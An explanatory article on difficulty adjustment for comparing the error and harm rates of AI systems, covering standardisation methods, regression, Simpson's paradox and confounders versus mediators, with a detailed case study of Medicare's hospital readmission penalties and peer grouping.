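# Adjusting for difficulty when comparing the error and harm rates of AI systems

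## What it means to adjust an error rate for difficulty

Adjusting an error rate for difficulty means estimating what it would be if all the systems being compared had handled the same kinds of cases. A plain error rate, errors divided by cases, reflects both how well a system works and how hard its cases are. Transcription software makes more mistakes in a noisy emergency ward than in a quiet office. A company that sold only to emergency wards would therefore look worse than a competitor that sold an equally good product to quiet offices.

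The methods are older than computers. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace them to disputes over death rates. In December 1843 the reformer Edwin Chadwick argued before the Statistical Society of London for comparing districts by the average age at which their inhabitants died. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts had the same distribution of ages, so a healthy district with many young families could still have a low average age at death. Within a month Neison had worked out the two calculations now called direct and indirect standardisation. Health researchers later applied them to hospitals, where doctors with poor results tend to answer that their patients are sicker. Iezzoni, in the textbook chapter *Getting Started and Defining Terms*, uses "risk adjustment" for any method that accounts for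 differences between patients before comparing their outcomes.

Buyers of AI systems now face the same problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a study of what lawyers need to know about AI tools, quotes legal educators who tell lawyers to ask for a known error rate, and it lists failure rates by task among its requirements. Those lawyers would learn little from a single overall rate, because failures vary with the question. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested eight AI systems on questions about the European Union's AI Act, and correctness tended to be lower on questions that a human annotator rated as harder. Two products tested on different sets of questions could therefore have different error rates only because one set was harder.

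### Two kinds of comparison

Adjusting for difficulty when comparing systems can avoid unfairly penalizing one for taking on harder work. For example, a hospital choosing between two transcription products wants to know which makes fewer errors, but each product's error record comes from its own customers, who have different microphones, accents and vocabulary.

Other comparisons are between groups of people served by one system. The hospital may want to know whether the product it has already bought makes more errors for some speakers than for others. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) use the term disaggregated evaluation for tests that report performance separately for each group. They explain that overall accuracy can hide errors that fall on a smaller group. If a test set holds 90 cases from one group and 10 from another, a system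 that gets every case right for the first group and every case wrong for the second is 90% accurate overall.

The arithmetic of adjustment is the same for both comparisons, but its meaning can change. When one system serves two groups, a difference in difficulty between their cases may be accidental, or it may be part of how the system fails one group. Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluations that aim to show that a disparity exists from those that aim to find its causes. They also warn that an evaluation meant to be conclusive must account for every other factor that affects performance, or it may report a disparity that is only a spurious correlation. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across groups whose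 cases differ.

### What goes into a rate

An *error rate* is the share of cases in which a system gives a wrong output. Someone has to decide what counts as wrong, and that decision can matter more than any adjustment. *One note in three* (2026) reports on errors in medical notes written by three AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a record. Depending on the review standard, the share of the same notes with at least one flagged error ranged from 28% to 97%. If reviewers used different standards to count errors, adjusting for difficulty cannot make the resulting rates comparable.

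A *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles. The amount of use in the denominator is the *exposure*. Calculating a harm rate requires both the number of events and the exposure. For example, ten crashes in two million miles is a harm rate of five crashes per million miles.

A system's or hospital's *case mix* is the breakdown of its cases by difficulty or by kind of person. *Difficulty* is how likely a case is to go wrong because of the case itself rather than the system. Researchers dispute whether these two causes can be separated, but the examples below assume that someone has correctly sorted the cases into easy and hard. Statisticians call each of these groups a stratum.

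### Direct standardisation

Suppose that two systems do the same job for different customers, and that each has handled 1,000 cases.

| | Easy cases | Error rate, easy | Hard cases | Error rate, hard | Raw error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 | 2% | 800 | 10% | 8.4% |
| System B | 800 | 3% | 200 | 12% | 4.8% |

System A has a lower error rate than system B on both easy and hard cases. It still made more errors in total, 84 compared with B's 48, because four-fifths of its cases were hard.

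Direct standardisation applies each system's own error rates to one common case mix, the *reference population*. If rᵢ is a system's error rate in stratum i, and wᵢ is the share of the reference population that belongs to stratum i, then

directly standardised rate = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

where the shares wᵢ add up to 1. With an even mix of easy and hard cases, A's rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0%, and B's is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 12% = 7.5%. The *raw gap*, the difference before adjustment, was 3.6 points in B's favour. The *adjusted gap* is 1.5 points in A's favour.

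The even mix was an arbitrary choice, but in this example it affects only the size of A's lead, because A does better in both strata. The lead is 1.2 points when 80% of cases are easy and 1.8 points when 80% are hard. The mix would determine the ranking if each system did better in a different stratum. Suppose B's error rate on easy cases were 1% instead of 3%. B would then have the lower adjusted rate on any reference population with more than two-thirds easy cases, and A would have the lower rate on any with fewer. Neither ranking is the true one, so a buyer should prefer the system that does better on a mix similar to their own work.

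Direct standardisation also needs an error rate for every system in every stratum, and real records often lack some of these rates. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals, one of which admits no children. That hospital's death rates for adults and elderly people are 20% higher than the other's. If an analyst leaves the missing stratum blank and applies national weights to the rest, its standardised rate is 12 deaths per 100 admissions, against 15 at the other hospital, so it appears 20% better. Rescaling the weights so that they again add up to 1 gives 16 against 15, which puts the hospitals in the right order but understates the difference. The same problem arises when nobody has yet used an AI product on some class of hard cases.

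### Indirect standardisation: observed over expected

The other classical method keeps each system's own case mix and changes the error rates. The analyst takes a standard error rate for each stratum, calculates how many errors the system would have made at those rates, and divides the errors it did make by that number:

observed / expected = Σ nᵢ rᵢ / Σ nᵢ sᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of cases the system handled in stratum i, rᵢ is its error rate there, and sᵢ is the standard rate. A ratio below 1 means the system made fewer errors than it would have made at the standard rates.

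Pooling the two systems above gives a usable standard. Together they made 28 errors on 1,000 easy cases (2.8%) and 104 errors on 1,000 hard cases (10.4%). At those rates, A would have made 200 × 2.8% + 800 × 10.4% = 88.8 errors. It made 84, a ratio of 0.95. B would have made 43.2 errors but made 48, a ratio of 1.11. A again does better than B after adjustment, although its raw error rate is higher.

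When the event is death, the result is the standardised mortality ratio, which is familiar in public health. Neison published an early one in 1851. Keiding and Clayton relate that 357 people of "intemperate habits" had died, compared with 110 expected from the general population's death rates, a ratio of 3.25. The method also requires only the total number of errors, not a breakdown by difficulty. If a vendor disclosed that total and how many easy and hard cases its product handled, an outsider could work out the ratio.

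The weakness of indirect standardisation is that each ratio refers to a different population. *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* explains that direct standardisation estimates what would happen if all the patients in the study received one centre's level of care, while indirect standardisation concerns what a centre achieves for the patients it has. Two hospitals that perform equally well can therefore get different ratios. Nicholl and colleagues describe two hypothetical hospitals, each with death rates of 80% for high-risk patients and 20% for low-risk patients, against national rates of 90% and 10%. The ratio is 1.05 for the hospital where 40% of patients are high-risk and 1.12 for the one where 30% are.

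So a ratio supports a comparison with the standard, but comparing two ratios is less reliable. In the example above, A's lead over B is safe because the rates within each stratum confirm it. The figures 0.95 and 1.11 alone would not have proved it. Direct standardisation avoids this fault, but it may mean judging a centre or product on cases it is never likely to handle.

### Regression adjustment

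The arithmetic is easy with two strata, but real cases differ in many traits at once, and the strata multiply until most of them are nearly empty. Nicholl and colleagues worked with about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals and a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient traits. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients.

Regression deals with this by fitting a formula to all the cases together. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, the usual choice is logistic regression. Applied to systems A and B, it reads

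log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β × hard + γ × B

where p is the probability of an error, "hard" is 1 for a hard case and 0 for an easy one, and "B" is 1 if system B handled the case and 0 if A did. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of an error. The computer chooses the α, β and γ that fit the data best, and e raised to the power γ is then the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of an error are higher with B than with A for cases of equal difficulty. Without the term for hard cases the odds ratio is 0.55, in B's favour. With it the odds ratio is about 1.3, in A's favour.

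Unlike the table of strata, the formula assumes that B's odds of error are higher than A's by the same factor on easy and hard cases. The odds ratio is actually about 1.5 on easy cases and 1.2 on hard ones. An analyst can remove this assumption by adding a term that lets the system's effect vary with difficulty. But with dozens of traits, they cannot add every such term, and leaving one out means guessing that the system's effect does not vary with that trait.

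To turn the fitted formula back into a rate, the analyst predicts the probability of an error for every case in the reference population, first as if A had handled it and then as if B had, and averages each set of predictions. *A simulation study of regression approaches for estimating risk ratios* gives the general version. For system s,

standardised rate = (1/N) Σ p̂(s, xⱼ)

where xⱼ stands for the traits of case j, N is the number of cases and p̂ is the predicted probability. With the extra term in the formula and an even mix of cases, this gives 6.0% for A and 7.5% for B, exactly as direct standardisation did.

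Small changes in the method of adjustment can affect the result. Roalfe, Holder and Wilson (2008), in *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression*, average the predictions on the logarithmic scale and convert to a rate only at the end. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias. The bias did not show in their survey of thyroid disease among 5,881 older people, where their method and direct standardisation both gave a prevalence of 2.34%. For A and B, whose error rates differ so much between strata, their method would give 4.5% and 6.1%.

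Regression can also supply the expected errors for an observed-over-expected ratio if the analyst adds up the predicted probabilities for each system's own cases. Nicholl and colleagues propose a hybrid that uses regression only to sort patients into about ten bands of predicted risk, then standardises directly across the bands. There are few enough bands that every hospital has patients in all of them. Two of the eight worst English hospitals under conventional direct standardisation fell outside the worst 40 under this method.

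AI evaluators have begun to use such models too. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to one family of them, and NIST's *New Report* describes its application to 22 large language models on three sets of test questions. Every model answered the same questions, so case mix could not differ between them. The regression instead estimated how hard each question was and how far the scores would carry over to similar questions. Giving every system the same cases is the cleanest way to compare systems, but it is seldom possible once they are in use, because the cases then come from customers.

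An adjusted rate depends partly on the model used to adjust it. Iezzoni describes a trial in which the state of Massachusetts gave 2.5 million hospital discharge records to the makers of four risk adjustment methods. For 2006, 28 hospitals had more deaths than expected according to at least one method, and 12 of those had fewer than expected according to at least one other. This may be partly because the methods excluded different patients; one used 95% of the discharges and another only 28%. Nobody could say which method was right, because there was no independent measure of hospital quality to check them against. *The Risks of Risk Adjustment* (Iezzoni, 1997) had earlier found the same kind of problem with rival scales for recording how ill patients are.

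### Simpson's paradox

The reversal between systems A and B is an instance of Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox more broadly than reversal, as any association that appears, vanishes or changes direction when one splits a population into parts.

System A can have a lower error rate than B on both easy and hard cases but a higher raw rate, because a raw rate is an average of the rates in the strata, weighted by each system's own case mix. This reversal requires A's error rate on hard cases (10%) to exceed B's rate on easy cases (3%), so that a large share of hard cases can raise A's average above B's. It also requires the case mix to differ between the systems, because if both had the same proportions of easy and hard cases, the system with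 the lower rate in both strata would have the lower rate overall.

Reversals occur in real data. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death in China, from a February 2020 report, with the share in Italy up to 9 March. Italy's rate was lower in every age group but higher overall, because most of its confirmed cases were in people aged 60 and over, while most of China's were in people aged 30 to 59. Full reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they appeared in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables, but cautions that real data need not behave like random tables. A shift that changes the size of a gap without reversing it requires less specific conditions.

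A result that has been adjusted for one trait can change when it is adjusted for another. The Danish economist Harald Westergaard showed this in 1882 with the deaths of Danish doctors, an example that Keiding and Clayton reproduce. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the doctors died. National death rates for men of the same ages predicted 301 deaths, a ratio of 1.13, which suggests that the profession was unhealthy. But doctors lived mostly in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher than in the countryside. Separate death rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the countryside predicted 392 deaths, a ratio of 0.87, which suggests that doctors were rather healthy. Westergaard advised splitting the material further until the results stopped changing. That advice works only if every trait one might split by is appropriate to adjust for.

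### A gap that disappears

A hypothetical transcription system serves two groups of speakers. In both groups, it errs on 5% of easy recordings and 30% of hard ones. Hard recordings make up 10% of group 1's recordings and 60% of group 2's, so the raw error rates are 7.5% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, a gap of 12.5 points. If both rates are recalculated for the same mix of easy and hard recordings, whatever that mix is, they are equal and the adjusted gap is zero.

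Suppose first that "hard" means street noise. People in group 2 more often record outdoors, beside traffic. The system treats a noisy recording from group 1 exactly as it treats a noisy recording from group 2, and if members of group 2 moved indoors their extra errors would go away. On this telling the noise is a *confounder*: something that affects the error rate, differs between the groups compared and is not a result of the system's conduct. An evaluator who adjusts for it can report that the system itself does not treat the groups differently. (Someone might reply that the developers ought to have built a system that copes with traffic. That reply amounts to denying that the noise is a confounder.)

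Now suppose that "hard" means an accent missing from the training data. The developers gathered recordings mostly from people who talk like group 1, and six in ten of group 2's recordings are in an accent the system never learned. Every figure is the same as before, but the recordings are now hard because of the developers' choice of data. The accent's absence from the training data is a *mediator*, a step in the process that leads the system to serve a group worse. Adjusting for a mediator hides part of the disparity. Here it hides all of it, so an evaluator who reported an adjusted gap of zero would be clearing the system of the fault that caused the errors.

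Von Kügelgen and colleagues give formulas that keep both parts of such a gap in sight. In their model age is a mediator between country and death, and they divide the total difference into a direct effect, which does not pass through age, and an indirect effect, which does. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares of stratum i in the recordings of groups 1 and 2, and let rᵢ and qᵢ be the error rates of the two groups in that stratum. Then

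direct effect = Σ aᵢ (qᵢ − rᵢ)

indirect effect = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) rᵢ

For the transcription system, the direct effect is zero because the groups have the same error rate in each stratum. The indirect effect is (0.4 − 0.9) × 5% + (0.6 − 0.1) × 30% = 12.5 percentage points, which is the entire gap. The formulas do not determine whether the developers should be held responsible for the indirect effect.

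More data would not settle whether to adjust, either. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing, in 1981, that the same table of numbers can call for opposite conclusions in different settings. If patients' sex influenced who took a drug, one should trust the separate results for men and women. If the patients are instead grouped by something the treatment changes, such as blood pressure, one should trust the combined result for the treatment's total effect. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any data generated by a model with a confounder could also have come from a model with a mediator. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) concludes that when to adjust is a causal question that statistical criteria cannot answer. To decide whether to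 adjust for difficulty, an evaluator therefore has to know where the difficulty comes from.

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) recounts that Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973, yet women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments the paper shows. Women and men had applied to different departments. Whether that clears the university depends on why they did so and whether the university influenced their choices.

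The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises people who score hospitals and health plans on which patient differences to adjust for. Its *Making Adjustments to Health Care Quality Scores* recommends adjusting for age and illness, to create a "level playing field". In most circumstances it advises against adjusting for race, income or education, on the grounds that this would hide evidence of unacceptable disparities. American hospitals that treat many poor patients have argued over the second recommendation for years, because it affected their financial penalties for readmissions.

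### A gap that the raw rates conceal

Adjustment does not always shrink a gap. In the next example one system again serves two groups, with 1,000 cases each.

| | Easy cases | Error rate, easy | Hard cases | Error rate, hard | Raw error rate | Rate on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 500 | 4% | 500 | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Group 2 | 800 | 7% | 200 | 22% | 10% | 14.5% |

The system makes 100 errors for each group, and the raw error rates are equal. But it is nearly twice as likely to make an error on an easy case from group 2 as on one from group 1, and it is also more likely to make an error on a hard case from group 2. The raw rates are equal because group 2 has a larger share of easy cases, which exactly offsets these differences. If half of each group's cases were easy and half were hard, group 2's adjusted error rate would be 4.5 percentage points higher.

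In Simpson's original example, a treatment and its control each succeeded in half of patients overall, although the treatment did better among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. The study examined whether training meant to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. The pooled results showed no such harm, but separating ambiguous contexts from clear ones showed that performance in the ambiguous contexts had significantly worsened for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

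## The dispute over hospital readmission penalties

In October 2012, Medicare, the US federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, began cutting payments to hospitals whose patients came back too often after discharge. Its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program adjusted for patients' age and illness but not for their poverty. Hospitals that treated many poor patients incurred penalties more often than others. Congress responded in 2016 with a compromise that is still in force. Medicare does not adjust readmission rates for poverty, but since October 2018 it has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of poor patients.

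### How Medicare calculates a penalty

Medicare first tried to reduce readmissions by publishing hospitals' readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, starting in 2009. But according to *Opinions on the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, a survey of hospital leaders, the 30-day readmission rate stayed near 20%. Congress then wrote penalties into the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The maximum penalty was 1% of a hospital's base Medicare payments for inpatient care in fiscal year 2013, which began in October 2012. The maximum rose to 2% for 2014 and 3% from 2015, according to KFF's *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*.

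The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes the method in its guide for hospitals, *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. The program counts unplanned returns to any acute care hospital within 30 days, whatever the new diagnosis. A patient who goes home after pneumonia and returns with kidney failure counts against the first hospital. The program now covers six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement.

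For each of these CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio:

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

This is a relative of the observed-over-expected ratio used in indirect standardisation. Both numbers come from a logistic regression that estimates a separate effect for every hospital. In simplified form,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = αₕ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that a patient returns, the x's are the patient's traits, such as age, sex and other illnesses, and αₕ is the level of risk particular to hospital h. To find the expected readmissions, CMS adds up the probabilities for the hospital's own patients as if an average hospital had treated them. For the predicted readmissions it uses the hospital's own αₕ instead. A ratio of 1.10 means that the hospital has about 10% more readmissions than an average hospital would have with the same patients,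 so far as the model can tell.

The numerator is a prediction rather than a count because counts from small hospitals are unreliable. If a hospital has few cases, the model pulls its αₕ towards the average, so a few chance readmissions do not produce an extreme ratio.

If something raises the risk of readmission but is missing from the list of traits, its effect can end up in αₕ. Suppose people with unstable housing return more often whichever hospital treats them. A hospital with many such patients will then have a higher αₕ and a higher ratio, even if its care is average.

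From fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2018, Medicare used the same threshold for every hospital. A ratio above 1 led to a penalty for any condition with at least 25 eligible cases (McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2019, *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*). The size of the penalty depended on the excess and on how much Medicare paid the hospital for that condition. For example, a hospital might receive $100 million in base payments, including $10 million for heart failure, and have only one ratio above 1, a 1.10 for heart failure. Medicare would treat 10% of the heart failure money, or $1 million, as payment for excess readmissions. That is 1% of the hospital's total, so Medicare would cut all of its base payments by 1%. A very good ratio for pneumonia would not reduce the penalty, because only ratios above the threshold enter the formula.

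### Why the formula left out poverty

Most of the quality standards that Medicare used came from the National Quality Forum, an organisation that reviews and endorses measures of health care. The Forum expected measures of patients' outcomes to adjust for illness but prohibited adjustment for social risk factors. The Forum's *Evaluation of the NQF Trial Period for Risk Adjustment for Social Risk* (2017) attributes the prohibition to a concern that adjustment could conceal inequalities in care and lower the standards for providers. The Forum preferred measures to report results separately by race and socioeconomic status.

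The policy had little effect on hospitals' finances until the measures, which had served mainly for information, began to determine payments. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, had long argued for social adjustment. It notes that in 2013 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, recommended adjusting the readmission penalties for socioeconomic factors.

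Safety-net hospitals were penalized more often than other hospitals. Banerjee, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2022), in *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals under Medicare’s Hospital Readmissions*, followed 1,915 hospitals from 2009 to 2016 and classed a quarter of them as safety-net hospitals, based on the share of patients who received income-based public benefits. Over the first four years of penalties, 72% of the safety-net hospitals were penalized every year, compared with 59% of the others. Their average penalty was also higher in 2013, at 0.37% of payments compared with 0.28%. By 2015 the averages no longer differed significantly, but safety-net hospitals were still penalized more often.

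The underlying difference in readmissions was small. In 2009, the readmission rate for heart failure patients, adjusted for age, sex and illness, was 25.2% at safety-net hospitals and 24.2% at the others. The gaps for heart attack and pneumonia were about half a percentage point. But a fixed threshold turns small differences into penalties if many hospitals are close to it.

Those figures don't show why the rates differed. Banerjee and colleagues list several influences on readmission that Medicare's model omitted, including low income, little education, unstable housing and a lack of social support. Safety-net hospitals might also have provided worse care on average, for example because they had less money. Both could be true, and a hospital's αₕ would combine the two effects.

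### The National Quality Forum's panel and trials

In 2014 the Forum asked a panel of 26 experts to reconsider its prohibition. The subject drew more public comments than any of its earlier projects, according to the National Quality Forum's *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014). The panel recommended that a measure should normally adjust for a social factor if there was both a reason to think the factor affected the outcome and statistical evidence that it did. It also recommended requiring anyone who proposed a measure with social adjustment to specify a version adjusted only for illness, with separate results for each social group, so that disparities stayed visible.

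CMS had paid for the panel's work but supported none of the draft's recommendations. According to McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2014), one reason was that social adjustment could lead to lower standards of care for disadvantaged people. The Forum's board compromised by lifting the prohibition for a trial period from April 2015 to April 2017.

During the trial, the National Quality Forum reviewed 303 measures, of which 93 used some form of risk adjustment. There was a plausible reason to adjust for social risk in 65 of the 93. Developers submitted only 21 measures with a social factor in the model, and the Forum endorsed or recommended 17 of them. For 43 measures, developers reported that social factors had a statistically significant effect, but that including them did not meaningfully change hospitals' results or improve the model. The Forum called this mismatch between theory and data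 one of the trial's most striking findings.

The readmission measures were among the most contested. The reviewing committee found a reason to consider social risk in 16 of 17 measures of admissions and readmissions, but voted to keep them without social adjustment. One developer had separated patient-level from hospital-level effects and found that the hospital level accounted for more of the association with readmission for social factors than for clinical factors. The developer concluded that adjustment might hide poor care. The finding is suggestive, but a hospital-level effect could come from the neighbourhood where the hospital's patients live rather than from its care. The Forum's approval committee endorsed the measures but said the issue was "not resolved".

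A second trial, funded by Medicare, covered measures submitted from late 2017 to spring 2020. The National Quality Forum's *Social Risk Trial Final Report* (2021) lists 317 measures, of which 125 used some form of risk adjustment. Of those 125, 38 (30%) included a social factor in the final model, compared with 23% in the first trial. The most common social factor was insurance status.

Poor data may partly explain the small effects. Doctors can use special diagnosis codes to record problems such as homelessness, but in 2017 only 1.4% of the 33.7 million people in traditional Medicare had such a code on record. Developers mostly relied on insurance, race or the average income of a postal district. None of the measures included loneliness or access to transport or food, although researchers consider all three important to health.

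The order of the tests also mattered. Developers often put illness into the model first and social factors second. If poor patients tend to be sicker, the illness variables absorb some of the effect of poverty, and only the remainder appears as a social effect. Poverty may therefore have a large influence on readmission even when the remainder is small. A formula that adjusts for illness already accounts for part of that influence, provided hospitals record illness equally well for rich and poor patients.

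At the end of the second trial, the Forum recommended that developers submit analyses of social risk with their measures from then on, and that reviewers decide separately for each measure whether it should be adjusted.

### The National Academies and ASPE

The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and medicine, examined the same question in a series of reports on social risk in Medicare payment, published in 2016 and 2017. The first report identified five kinds of social risk factor likely to influence results. The American Hospital Association's *NAM report identifies social risk factors that may influence Medicare measure performance* lists them: a person's social and economic position; race, ethnicity and culture; gender; relationships; and home and neighbourhood.

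A later report in the series grouped the available methods into four categories:

- reporting results separately for patients with and without social risk factors
- adjusting the performance scores
- adjusting the payments directly, without changing the scores
- redesigning the incentives, for example by paying hospitals for improving on their own past results

The categories separated the decision about what readmission rate to publish from the decision about how much to fine a hospital, which people in the earlier dispute had often treated as one. A payer can publish a hospital's unadjusted rate without fining the hospital for all of it.

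The second body was the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Planning and Evaluation (ASPE), a research and policy office in the federal health department. Its 2016 report to Congress covered nine Medicare payment programs. *Evaluating How Safety-Net Hospitals Are Identified* recounts that in all nine, nearly every type of safety-net provider was more likely than others to incur a penalty or miss a bonus. ASPE also found that patients with social risk factors had worse outcomes on some measures regardless of who treated them, which supports the hospitals' complaint. But providers with many such patients performed worse than others, and some of the difference remained after adjustment. Differences in care could explain what remained, but so could incomplete data on poverty.

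ASPE's second report, in 2020, advised researchers studying the causes of differences in performance to assess bias among providers and in the health system, and to distinguish it from patients' needs. Congress had already changed the penalties by then.

### Peer grouping

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required Medicare to compare each hospital with others that serve a similar proportion of dually eligible patients. These patients qualify both for Medicare and for full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Dual eligibility is a rough indicator of poverty, but Medicare already records it for every patient.

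Since fiscal 2019 CMS has sorted hospitals into five equal groups by the share of their Medicare stays that involve such patients. In the first year the lowest group had less than 13.7% and the highest more than 31%. The threshold for a penalty is no longer 1 but the median excess readmission ratio in the hospital's own group. The federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives this calculation for the money that Medicare attributes to excess readmissions:

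excess payments = Σ paymentᵢ × (ratioᵢ − peer medianᵢ) × M

Here paymentᵢ is what Medicare pays the hospital for all its cases of condition i, and the sum includes only conditions for which the hospital's ratio exceeds the median. M is a correction that keeps Medicare's total savings the same as under the old method. If the hospital in the earlier example belonged to a group with a median of 1.04 for heart failure, its excess would fall from 0.10 to 0.06 and its penalty from 1% to 0.6%, before the correction.

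CMS's overview of the program, also titled *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, confirms that total savings must stay the same, so lower penalties for some hospitals mean higher penalties for others. A hospital with few poor patients can now incur a penalty even with a ratio below 1 if most of its peers have lower ratios.

McCarthy and colleagues measured the effect by applying both methods to the same records of 3,173 hospitals, for four medical conditions. The table shows the share of hospitals with a penalty for fiscal 2019.

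| | Old method | Peer grouping |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,173 hospitals | 79.07% | 75.04% |
| Fifth with the most dual-eligible patients (634) | 91.64% | 77.60% |
| Other hospitals (2,539) | 75.94% | 74.40% |

The gap between the poorest fifth and the rest shrank from 15.7 percentage points to 3.2. In all, 217 hospitals escaped a penalty and 89 incurred one they would have avoided before. Between fiscal 2018 and 2019, the actual median reduction fell from 0.46% of base payments to 0.28% in the poorest fifth and rose from 0.32% to 0.35% among the rest. Healio's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program led to shift in excess readmission penalties* (2019) describes a study by Karen Joynt Maddox, who projected that safety-net hospitals would pay over $22 million less in 2019.

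These numbers show that the reform moved money in the intended direction, but only a separate measure of quality could show whether the new penalties match the quality of care more closely than the old ones did. The count of hospitals also makes the relief look larger than it was, because the hospitals that escaped a penalty were mostly small. They had a median of 65 beds, compared with 176 for hospitals penalized under both methods.

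Most hospitals still received a penalty under peer grouping because a readmission ratio above the peer group's median for a single condition is enough to trigger one. About half of each group is above the median for any given condition. A hospital can reduce its readmissions every year and still lose money if its peers improve as fast.

### Gaps inside hospitals

Comparing hospitals does not show whether each one serves its poor patients as well as its richer ones. In 2018 CMS began sending hospitals confidential reports on the difference between these two groups within each hospital. In *Factors Associated With Disparities in Hospital Readmission Rates*, Silvestri, Goutos and colleagues (2022) used the same method to test how much of the difference came from conditions outside the hospital.

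They studied about 2.5 million patients aged 65 or over who were admitted to hospital for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between July 2014 and June 2017. For each hospital, they estimated the difference in readmission risk between two patients with the same average set of illnesses, one with dual eligibility and one without. They then added to the model state rules on Medicaid eligibility, the local supply of primary care, and about ten traits of the patient's neighbourhood, such as income, vacant housing and the share of households without a car.

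Before adjustment for community factors, the poorer patient had the higher risk at more than 97% of hospitals for every condition. The median gap was 1.00 percentage point for heart attack, 0.82 for heart failure and 0.53 for pneumonia. After adjustment, the gaps were 0.87, 0.67 and 0.42, so community factors accounted for 13% to 21% of the median gap. Hospitals' rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 between the two versions.

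Silvestri and colleagues see the remaining variation as room for hospitals to improve. Their results weaken the claim that a hospital's surroundings explain its gap. They are less informative about the patients themselves, because a neighbourhood average is a poor guide to whether a particular person lives alone or can afford medicine. A gap in almost every hospital could mean that almost every hospital serves poor patients less well, or that poor patients face similar difficulties at home everywhere. The statistical method also pulls each hospital's estimate towards the overall average, which can make exceptions look rarer than they are.

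### How hospitals responded

After Congress announced the program, readmissions fell at least as much at safety-net hospitals as at other hospitals. Banerjee and colleagues compared rates from before the announcement with those from 2014 to 2016. Heart attack readmissions fell by 2.7 percentage points at safety-net hospitals and 2.6 at the others, and heart failure readmissions fell by 2.4 and 2.3. For pneumonia, the decline was 0.23 points larger at safety-net hospitals, a statistically significant difference. Safety-net hospitals still incurred more penalties. Since all the hospitals were in the program, the comparison cannot establish how much of the decline was due to penalties.

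The results on race are less encouraging. Chaiyachati, Qi and Werner (2018), in *Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates After Medicare’s Hospital Readmissions Reduction*, analysed 58.2 million discharges of Black and white Medicare patients between 2007 and 2015. They adjusted for age, sex, illness, dual eligibility and type of hospital. The table gives their estimated readmission rates at safety-net hospitals.

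| Start or end of period | White patients | Black patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 | 17.34% | 18.39% | 1.05 |
| April 2010, after the Act passed | 17.08% | 18.32% | 1.24 |
| October 2012, when penalties began | 15.72% | 15.91% | 0.19 |
| September 2015 | 15.64% | 16.30% | 0.66 |

At safety-net hospitals, the racial gap in readmissions nearly closed between the passage of the law and the first penalties in October 2012, then partly reopened. At other hospitals, the gap narrowed less before the penalties and stayed about the same afterwards. The widening at safety-net hospitals came from conditions that the program did not cover. For heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, which it did cover, the gap showed no significant trend after the penalties began.

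One possible explanation is that penalties led safety-net hospitals to move scarce staff and money to the conditions that counted towards the penalties, but the timing does not prove this. Hospitals knew from 2010 that penalties were coming, and Medicare calculates them from earlier years' records, so hospitals already faced financial pressure before October 2012. Other parts of the Affordable Care Act also took effect in those years. The evidence does not support a simple claim that penalties narrowed racial gaps, nor does it show that they caused the later widening.

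It is also unclear whether the relief from peer grouping weakened hospitals' efforts to improve, because McCarthy and colleagues compared penalties under two formulas, not readmissions before and after the change. There is reason to doubt a large effect, since more than three-quarters of the poorest fifth still incurred a penalty and each additional excess readmission still cost them money. But their median penalty fell by more than a third, and a smaller penalty may be easier to ignore. A test would have to track readmissions in hospitals just above and just below the boundary between two peer groups, where similar hospitals face different thresholds.

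### Medicare policy since 2025

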